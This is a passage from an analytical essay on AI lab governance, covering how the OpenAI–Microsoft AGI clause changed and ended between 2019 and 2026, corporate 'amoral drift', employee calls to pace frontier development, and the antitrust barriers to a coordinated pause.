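Defenders of settled rights can reply that the old arrangement, which depended on judging whether the lab had reached AGI, also distorted that judgment. If declaring AGI frees a lab from a costly licence, outsiders can't tell whether a declaration reflects the technology or the lab's finances. When the licence has a fixed end date, calling a model AGI doesn't affect it, so both companies can discuss the question more honestly.

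This is a good argument against an undefined trigger controlled by one side, but it doesn't show that a partner should have rights to AGI. The companies could instead have agreed on an early end date or a price at which OpenAI could buy back the licence. A fixed date also creates pressure to release models sooner, because each month OpenAI delays a model leaves Microsoft one month less to sell it before 2032.

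In the October 2025 deal, Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider. The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala called this a "major concession", though he also thought Microsoft had been struggling to supply enough computing power. In his view, Microsoft received "technological certainty and long-term IP access" in exchange.

### When they accept that a model should wait

Supporters of early release accept that some models should be delayed or withheld. OpenAI has written that a model's risks may sometimes be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. Anthropic went further in 2023 and described "pessimistic scenarios" in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. It wrote that its role would then be to warn others and help prevent the development of dangerous AI. In somewhat less hopeless cases, the response might be to halt AI progress while safety research caught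 up. Because signs of such a scenario might be sudden and hard to spot, Anthropic said it should act as though one were possible until it had enough evidence otherwise.

OpenAI's concessions became more concrete in 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August), it tied the pace of development to the state of its safeguards, after the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. By late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was arguing that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful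 behaviour.

These concessions change the original argument for iterative deployment, which was that releasing a model is the way to learn about it. OpenAI now accepts that some models are too risky even to keep training without better safeguards.

Altman and Brockman set a further limit in November 2026, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They still considered it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but worried that even a well-behaved system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

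But a lab that believes it must stay at the frontier finds it hard to pause while its rivals continue. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its own pause in training and evaluation hurt its competitive position. In September Altman suggested a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, and in November he and Brockman proposed that all frontier labs show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each new capability threshold. They did not specify where the first threshold should be or what a lab would have to do to pass it.

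## The case that private agreements cannot set the pace

If a lab would lose too much by pausing while its rivals carry on, its charter or trust may not slow it down much. Some lawyers, lawmakers and AI researchers therefore conclude that the pace has to be set by law, or by all the leading labs together. They think a company will break even sincere promises to itself if keeping them does it enough harm.

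### How companies drift from their missions

The theory behind this view comes from corporate law. In 2017 Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart, who later signed the letter against OpenAI's restructuring, described "amoral drift", the tendency of public companies to gradually abandon their social commitments. The law professor Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply the idea to AI companies, in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the Harvard Law Review, develops it further.

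Hart and Zingales start with a company that gives up some profit to avoid doing harm. A bidder offers to buy its shares at a higher price, planning to drop the restraint. Suppose one small shareholder would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. If his refusal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stopping the takeover, refusing is worth 50 cents to him, so he sells. The other shareholders reason the same way, even if all of them liked the company as it was. Directors who see this coming drop the restraint themselves to keep control. Many also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can drop its restraint even without a bidder.

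The usual remedy is to move power from shareholders to a protected board, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic did. This does work against bidders. When a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI in February 2025, Altman rejected it immediately.

### Staff and suppliers who own shares

According to the Harvard chapter, the labs protected themselves against the wrong people. It gives the name "superstakeholders" to employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in a lab's future profits, and argues that they can undo a structure that shareholders can't touch:

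1. A frontier lab needs skilled researchers and computing power, and both are scarce.
2. A young company rarely earns enough to pay for them in cash, and banks are reluctant to lend to it, so it pays partly in shares.
3. People who own shares want different things. An employee on a salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, prefers a stable company. A part-owner has more to gain from a risky strategy that might pay off enormously.
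4. The board puts the mission first in some decision, and the shares look likely to lose value.
5. The researchers threaten to leave, which is easy when rivals want to hire them, and the supplier can offer them jobs or withhold its machines.
6. The board has to back down or keep legal control of a company that can no longer do its work.

The chapter's main example is OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, when staff threatened to leave for Microsoft and the directors took Altman back. Employees had a lot to lose. Investors were pulling out of deals to buy their shares, and a sale that went ahead the following February valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Altman had told an interviewer before the crisis that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

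The chapter is convincing on how staff and a supplier can overrule a board, but it is weaker evidence that they did so for the money. It is openly speculative about what happened, and employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or anger that the board had barely explained itself.

### Could a better structure prevent it?

One remedy would be to tie pay to safety, giving employees more shares if the lab meets its safety goals and fewer if it has accidents. But safety is hard to measure, so whoever measures it would have great influence over everyone's pay. These awards also usually run for about three years, so they would do little to restrain a researcher whose work might cause harm in ten years.

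Another remedy is to borrow the money and pay staff and suppliers in cash. Legal scholars have proposed low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. Because this would dilute the existing owners, they would have a reason to defend the mission. But lenders would be hard to find, since a startup can't sell such loans to the general public and few large investors will accept a low return for the sake of a mission.

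Giving the mission's guardians more power also has risks. In an abstract posted by LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard write that only one earlier company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, had let self-appointed guardians override investors in this way. In their view, those guardians harmed the investors and achieved the opposite of their mission.

Drift isn't universal, however. Companies owned by charitable foundations are fairly common in Europe. The research that the Harvard chapter reviews finds them relatively profitable and suggests that foundation ownership helps preserve a mission. But they may be a poor guide to labs that need to raise tens of billions of dollars in a year.

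Tallarita accepted that good corporate governance could help for a time. But in a passage quoted by Board Agenda, he said it could not be a "long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

### DeepMind and Google

DeepMind, a London lab whose founders also worried about the dangers of AGI, tried to secure its independence before OpenAI existed. When it sold itself to Google in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board, but never published a list of its members. DeepMind's leaders then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one.

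This was a simpler failure than the one at OpenAI. Google owned DeepMind outright and paid for its research, so it could refuse. A lab's bargaining power is greatest before it takes the money, and DeepMind had left the hardest part of the negotiation until afterwards.

### The abandoned testing agreement

Agreements between labs might avoid some of these problems, because a lab that accepts a burdensome rule at least knows that its rival has accepted it too. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement that would have let each run safety tests on the other's models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), which relies on a podcast's summary of other reporting, reports that they had started on formal contracts when they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

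Ehsan suggests possible reasons. Testers would learn where a rival's model is weak, and could use its answers to train a cheaper imitation. A competitor's written warning would also be damaging evidence in court if the lab released the model anyway and it hurt someone. Musk, who has raised a similar idea, said the liability "would be enormous".

These guesses are plausible but unconfirmed. A warning that creates no legal risk is easy to ignore, so if fear of liability was decisive, the legal risk that might have made the agreement work also gave the lawyers a reason to reject it. A law requiring such tests of every lab would at least remove the advantage of staying out.

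Labs do cooperate when it protects their business. In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through an industry body to catch Chinese competitors copying their models.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

By the summer of 2026, many people inside the labs were saying that their labs could not slow down alone. In June, Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reproduces the full text.

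The signatories warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, and they don't specify what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last or who would enforce it.

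Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. After the Hugging Face break-in, Altman told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

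This complicates the theory of drift. Many of these people presumably own shares, yet they asked for something that could make those shares less valuable. Employees who can force a board to speed up could also force it to slow down. But signing a statement is much less of a sacrifice than resigning, and the signatories asked the government to act instead of threatening their employers.

Critics objected to the statement for different reasons. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive: "It is their company. They could just stop." Others suspected established labs of wanting rules that would keep out newcomers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could kill everyone, thought the wording was far too mild. He argued that a bridge would be closed immediately if engineers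 disagreed this much about its safety. Mowshowitz defended the vague wording because it allowed people who disagreed about the size of the danger to sign.

Sinofsky's objection is only partly fair. A lab can stop, but if it stops alone, it mostly changes which lab is in front. Getting every lab to stop also looks difficult. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, complained that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

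### Resignations and the September calls

On 3 September, the sponsors of AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They wanted this framework in addition to legislation because they expected AI to move faster than government.

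Five days later Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he was leaving. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly supported him but stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

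On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown and independent auditors. He argued that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, agreed with him the same day.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports in *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

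When OpenAI's staff used resignation to put pressure on the company in 2023, they threatened to leave all at once. People who leave one at a time can draw attention to a danger, but they don't stop the work. If only the most worried employees take Bengio's advice to resign, the colleagues who remain will be less worried. His appeal would put pressure on the labs only if more people left than the labs could replace.

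### What antitrust law allows

Even labs that want to slow down together may not be free to agree on it. American law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026), the legal risk depends on how the labs arrange the pause:

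| Arrangement | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab decides alone whether to pause | Little, because the labs have agreed nothing |
| Each lab signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Moderate, because one lab's failed test can still halt another lab's work |
| The labs promise one another to pause | High, because a court might refuse to consider the reasons |
| A law makes every lab stop at a set threshold | Very little, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

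The features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Arguing that the agreement protects the public might not help, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to an argument based on catastrophic risks from AI, but a lab would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

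Official guidance is little help, because in December 2024 the federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they opened an inquiry into replacing the guidelines, according to the American Action Forum.

Within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers don't object to a lab slowing down by itself, or to labs asking for an exemption. The lawsuit shows that the legal risk is real, although the case looks weak if it depends mainly on executives publicly endorsing one another's views, since the subscribers have to prove an actual agreement.

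Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations, while Altman said the labs needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley opposed the waiver, saying there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate in this way. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also consider the request a ruse, though they want safety talks under a different arrangement.

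### Slow governments and foreign rivals

Anyone who wants a law to set the pace has to explain how legislators will pass one in time. Amodei himself compares political institutions, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Trump has rejected the labs' calls for regulation.

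Some of the same money is also spent to influence legislators. Alex Bores, one of the state sponsors, has accused technology companies of publicly asking for rules while paying lobbyists to defeat them. He cited OpenAI's efforts against compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts.

An American law would not bind Chinese labs either. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause." The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* answers that slowing American labs would also slow Chinese labs, which would have less capable American models to draw on. That is probably true of labs that copy American models, but they might slow down less than the American labs, so the American lead could still shrink. The argument about competing companies also applies to countries. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, notes that most governments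 outside the European Union have hesitated to regulate AI for fear of losing competitive advantage.

Private rules have also sometimes held. AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But labs that follow a private rule when it delays a release by weeks might not follow it if the delay were years.

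## How the OpenAI–Microsoft AGI clause worked and why it ended

Under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, once OpenAI had built AGI, Microsoft would lose its claim to the technology, however much it had invested. The companies agreed to this "AGI clause" in 2019, reportedly tied it to a profit figure in 2023, added a panel of outside experts in October 2025 and dropped it in April 2026. OpenAI never declared that it had built AGI while the clause was in force, so nobody had to apply it.

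### The 2019 contract

When Microsoft invested its first $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. For almost seven years, outsiders knew the original clause mainly from that phrase. Brockman told Fortune that the licensing was meant to fund building AGI. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* reports that it was OpenAI that insisted on keeping AGI out of the deal.

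The 36-page contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The companies took this definition almost word for word from OpenAI's Charter, a statement of purpose, and used it to decide what each would own.

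OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, reports that this would have cut Microsoft off from future models. Testimony by Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, is consistent with this. The early agreements gave Microsoft no interest in OpenAI's technology after AGI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). Willison describes a harsher effect, saying that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would have become void.

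If Microsoft lost access only to AGI and whatever came after it, it could keep selling software built on older models while it looked for a replacement, but if it lost access to everything, it would have to withdraw that software. The phrase "pre-AGI technologies" fits the first reading better, because it describes which technology Microsoft had licensed and sets no date for giving it back.

Neither GeekWire nor The Verge mentions a procedure for challenging a declaration. Without one, Microsoft would have had to sue and ask a judge what "most economically valuable work" meant. Microsoft had approval rights over "Major Decisions", which amounted to a veto because it had supplied 85% of the limited partners' money. GeekWire's examples of these decisions include changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners, and a merger or dissolution, but not a declaration of AGI.

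Microsoft's executives probably accepted these terms because they didn't expect the clause to matter for a long time. In early 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, told colleagues that nothing he saw on a visit to OpenAI the year before had looked like an "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, was also unworried by the cap on Microsoft's profits. She pointed out in July 2019 that it was larger than 90% of public companies, and was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". If OpenAI succeeded, she expected Microsoft to profit mainly through Azure, its cloud-computing business, and a clause about a distant technology put little of that profit at risk.

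### The $100 billion test

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had agreed on a different test in 2023. In the passage Willison quotes, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its earliest investors, including Microsoft, could receive. Documents OpenAI had given to investors put those profits at about $100 billion. The Verge's *OpenAI, Microsoft, and the $100 billion AGI question* (2024) called this a difficult task for a company "with no path toward profitability in sight".

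The $100 billion figure seems to measure what OpenAI might owe its investors, and has little to do with intelligence. Microsoft's profits were capped at $20 billion on its 2019 investment, $12 billion on its 2021 investment and $60 billion on its 2023 investment, for a total of $92 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court, in which Microsoft aimed for exactly that return. The other $8 billion or so presumably belonged to OpenAI's other early investors. Microsoft would therefore lose its licence only once OpenAI's technology could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft the full amount allowed under its caps.

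This protected Microsoft well, except that OpenAI's board could have declared AGI based on a forecast, since a system can have the ability to earn $100 billion before it has earned anything. The reported wording also includes no time limit. A business making $5 billion in profit a year would reach $100 billion in 20 years, which few people would consider a sign of AGI. It is unclear whether the profit test replaced the 2019 definition or was added to it.

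In 2023, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI following its founding terms exactly. In his story, OpenAI built a benevolent superintelligence, paid investors their capped return, said "bye", and went back to working for humanity. The investors wailed, but "they had no legal recourse", and soon nobody "needed any Microsoft products".

Levine was joking, but on paper the profit caps and the AGI clause together would have let OpenAI dismiss its investors just as its technology became most valuable. His story leaves out Microsoft's practical power over OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft's servers and could not change its structure without Microsoft's consent.

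### The 2025 negotiations

That second dependence determined the next version. On 27 December 2024, a day after the $100 billion test became news, OpenAI announced that it would unwind its capped-profit structure. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" on OpenAI's board but confirmed that its approval rights from 2019 covered the conversion, GeekWire reports. OpenAI was under more time pressure than Microsoft, because a SoftBank-led financing depended on OpenAI completing the conversion by the end of 2025. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it failed, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

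OpenAI wanted permission to convert and more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere and sell through other companies. Microsoft wanted rights that would survive AGI and a large stake in the new company. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, estimated OpenAI's value at $122–177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, estimated it at $353 billion. A low estimate presumably suited Microsoft because its capped claim was a fixed sum, which would be a bigger share of a less valuable company.

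OpenAI and Microsoft signed a memorandum on 11 September 2025, gave themselves 45 days to settle the terms, and closed the deal on 28 October. New investors had diluted Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion. Fortune (2025) wrote that at first glance Microsoft had extracted significant concessions, and on AGI it clearly had.

### The October 2025 terms

The companies summarized the new agreement in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). Some press accounts have garbled it, so the exact wording is important.

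OpenAI still had to declare AGI first, and an independent expert panel would then verify the declaration. (GeekWire writes that the panel would make the declaration itself, but that is not what the companies announced.) The panel could stop a premature declaration, which Microsoft had reportedly feared, but it had no role if OpenAI made no declaration. The companies did not announce who would choose the experts, how long they could take, or what definition they would use. If AGI still meant the ability to earn the investors' maximum profit, it could no longer be measured, because the same restructuring abolished the profit caps that set the maximum.

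Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran through 2032 and included models made after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". This reversed the main effect of the 2019 clause. The guardrails might have preserved a little of that effect if they allowed OpenAI to withhold a dangerous model from Microsoft, but the companies did not explain what the guardrails were or who would set them.

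OpenAI and Microsoft set separate terms for "research IP", their name for the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop models. Microsoft would keep its rights to these methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The rights had practical value because Microsoft's agreements also allowed it to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and, in future, one for every ten OpenAI employees.

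The companies wrote that research IP does not include models' weights, their architecture, or the code for running and fine-tuning them, and that Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some reports wrongly said that the research IP term meant Microsoft would lose the weights at AGI.

One important exception is that research IP includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. In his notes on the deal, Lockwood found the boundary between research IP and other IP unclear, and that ambiguity matters most for these models. Once the panel had verified AGI, OpenAI could apparently withhold a new model from Microsoft by not releasing it to anyone. If OpenAI released the model, Microsoft could sell it too. The deal would therefore have given OpenAI a commercial reason, in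 addition to any safety reason, to hold back its best models after AGI.

Until AGI, Microsoft's IP rights would remain exclusive, and Azure would be the only cloud to offer OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. OpenAI could spread its revenue-share payments to Microsoft over a longer period, but it would keep sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, which gave it a new motive for declaring AGI. If the share is 20%, as the press reports, OpenAI pays Microsoft $10 billion for every $50 billion of revenue.

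Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which it evidently had not been before. If it used OpenAI's IP to do this before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to "compute thresholds", presumably limits on the computing power used to train them. The thresholds were "significantly larger" than the systems labs were then using to train leading models, so they would hardly have restricted Microsoft at first. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* counted Microsoft as a new entrant in the race.

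In exchange, OpenAI was able to go ahead with its conversion and gained more freedom to do business with other companies. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, though OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Six days after the deal closed, OpenAI signed a seven-year contract with Amazon's cloud business.

### No change in February, a new deal in April

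On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. The same day, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their own agreement was unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence was still exclusive, and OpenAI still owed it a share of any revenue from deals with other cloud providers. The contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it "remains the same", though the companies still didn't publish the definition.

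According to the statement, Azure was also still the only host for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, in which the model handles each request while retaining no information from earlier ones. This applied even to requests that came out of OpenAI's collaboration with Amazon. The arrangement had become awkward because Amazon was putting tens of billions of dollars into OpenAI, and some of the resulting business would run on its main competitor's machines.

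Exactly two months later the companies changed the terms after all. In the April announcement, OpenAI set out these changes:

- Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.
- OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, although they will normally ship first on Azure.
- Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.
- OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

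The companies did not mention AGI in the announcement. Willison inferred from the last phrase that the clause no longer applied, and The Verge, in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*, reported that the companies had officially dropped it. Because the announcement also didn't mention the expert panel, the compute thresholds or research IP, AGI may still be able to end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods before 2030, but it no longer affects the licence or the payments.

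The companies published neither the percentage nor the cap. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) gives the share as 20% and calls the cap unspecified. PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026), an analysts' note, puts the cap at $38 billion, a less certain figure than the 20%, and forecasts that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of revenue.

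The April terms still seem to be in force. In July, Malik (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* that the companies had revised their partnership "again". But he describes Microsoft's loss of exclusive access, which dates from April, so his article is probably a late account of the same deal.

| Agreement | Test for AGI | Who decides | What follows |
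|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no rights to AGI or later technology |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits for the earliest investors | OpenAI's board | As in 2019 |
| October 2025 | A definition that the companies have not published | OpenAI declares, then an expert panel verifies | Microsoft's exclusivity, research IP and revenue share end, but it keeps models and products through 2032 |
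| April 2026 | None for the licence or payments | Nobody | The licence and payments continue unchanged |

### If OpenAI declared AGI on 1 January 2027

Suppose that OpenAI's board declares on 1 January 2027 that its newest model is AGI, and that Microsoft disagrees.

Under the 2019 contract, Microsoft has no right to the new model or its successors from that day. On the milder reading, it can keep selling office software that runs on a 2026 model. But OpenAI can license AGI to Microsoft's competitors, and customers will notice. Microsoft still owns its capped share of OpenAI's profits. To get the new model, it has to persuade a court that the board was wrong about "most economically valuable work", and it may lose a year or two of sales in the meantime.

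Under the 2023 agreement, the board also has to argue that its technology can generate about $100 billion. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to Particle News, so the board would be relying on a forecast. The profit required to count as AGI might also rise each year. The cap on Microsoft's 2023 investment was due to grow by 20% a year from January 2025, which would take it from $60 billion to $86.4 billion after two years. If the AGI threshold rose with the cap, it would now be about $126 billion.

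Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft loses nothing on 1 January. It may even gain, because the compute thresholds applied only before OpenAI declared AGI. If the agreement is read literally, the declaration alone would allow Microsoft to use OpenAI's IP to train its own AGI at any scale.

If the panel agrees with OpenAI on 1 July 2027, Microsoft's exclusivity ends, OpenAI's revenue no longer adds to what it owes Microsoft, and Microsoft loses its rights to research IP three and a half years early. Microsoft can still use the new model, and later ones that OpenAI releases, for another five and a half years. If the panel disagrees, OpenAI continues to owe a share of its revenue, and may have lifted the limits on a competitor without gaining anything in return. These terms give OpenAI's board reason to be cautious about declaring AGI.

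Under the April 2026 agreement, Microsoft can use the new model through 2032 with or without the AGI declaration. Other companies can use it too if OpenAI licenses it to them. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft through 2030 or until the payments reach the cap. Unless the research IP term has survived, the declaration has no commercial effect on Microsoft.

Most of the bargaining power had shifted from OpenAI to Microsoft by October 2025. Under the first two agreements, OpenAI could withhold AGI from Microsoft. After the October deal, it could only end Microsoft's exclusivity and some payments, and withhold some research methods. That deal gave up the public-interest part of the clause, the promise that no commercial partner would have rights to AGI. The later April amendment gets the attention because it ended the clause entirely.

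### Why the companies dropped it

In April the companies gave only a general explanation for the amendment, saying it would simplify the partnership and give both sides flexibility and certainty. Outsiders can point to three more specific pressures: the risk of litigation, OpenAI's planned share sale, and its deals with other cloud providers.

The clause carried a real risk of litigation. In his complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, Musk alleged that OpenAI had already reached the threshold of AGI. He cited GPT-4, released in March 2023, which Microsoft's own scientists had called an "early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI. If a court had agreed with him, GPT-4 might have fallen outside Microsoft's licence. The argument would have become easier to make as models improved, and OpenAI and Microsoft might have ended up fighting over it themselves.

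No public evidence shows that fear of a lawsuit prompted the amendment that ended the clause. The companies announced it in the week the trial began, too late to affect a case about their earlier conduct. The Information reported that the judge told jurors the case was about broken promises and wasn't a technical one. They therefore did not have to decide whether any model was AGI. Ending the clause may even have looked bad, because Musk's lawyers used Nadella's testimony to show that Microsoft had gained more and more control over OpenAI's technology, and the new agreement confirmed that Microsoft would keep its licence after AGI.

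The planned share sale is a better explanation. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in May 2026 and on track for one of the largest stock market listings ever, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In March it told prospective investors that its reliance on Microsoft for money and computing power was a business risk, Particle News reports, though a spokesperson called the language standard. A company selling shares to the public has to describe its important contracts, and OpenAI would have had trouble explaining that a large part of its costs depended on when an unnamed panel would apply an unpublished definition of AGI.

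The share sale explains the cap on payments better than it explains the end of the clause. PitchBook's analysts concluded that without the $38 billion cap, OpenAI could not stop burning cash before its infrastructure spending peaks. But a cap and an AGI clause can coexist, and public shareholders might have liked both, because a verified AGI would have stopped the revenue share even sooner. OpenAI probably gave up this chance of an early end in return for a limit on the total, which it could state in a prospectus. In exchange, Microsoft got payments that OpenAI could not cut short by declaring AGI.

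OpenAI's deals with other cloud providers are the explanation for the clause's end with the strongest evidence. OpenAI had promised to spend about $665 billion on computing power through 2030, far more than it had promised Microsoft. In February it had to state publicly that Azure would still host its stateless APIs, even for business that came through Amazon. That restriction ended in April. By the end of July, Amazon had completed a $50 billion investment and held roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

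Microsoft could give up the exclusivity because, as Hood had predicted, most of its income from OpenAI came from Azure. Even if OpenAI's revenue had doubled from its 2025 level, a 20% share would have been only about $5 billion of the $24.1 billion that Microsoft booked from OpenAI in the year to June 2026. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026).

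Once Microsoft gave up exclusivity, the AGI clause controlled very little. Under the October deal, if an expert panel had verified AGI, Microsoft would have been left with a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and OpenAI could have sold through any cloud. The April amendment gave both companies those terms without a declaration of AGI. Only the revenue share and perhaps the research IP still depended on the panel, and both companies had good reasons to prefer a fixed schedule for the revenue-share payments. Most likely, they negotiated away the terms the clause controlled one at a time, without setting out to abolish it, until dropping the rest was easier than keeping the panel.

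## Whether a contract can define AGI

On 3 September 2026, four months after OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the AGI clause, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model. *GPT-6 Is Much More Capable but the Industry Still Disagrees on AGI* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reported that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level or spiritual idea. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test.

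Brockman's remark had no contractual effect when he made it in September. If he had made it in March, lawyers would have had to work out whether it counted as a declaration of AGI, and an expert panel might have had to rule on it.

### What a trigger needs

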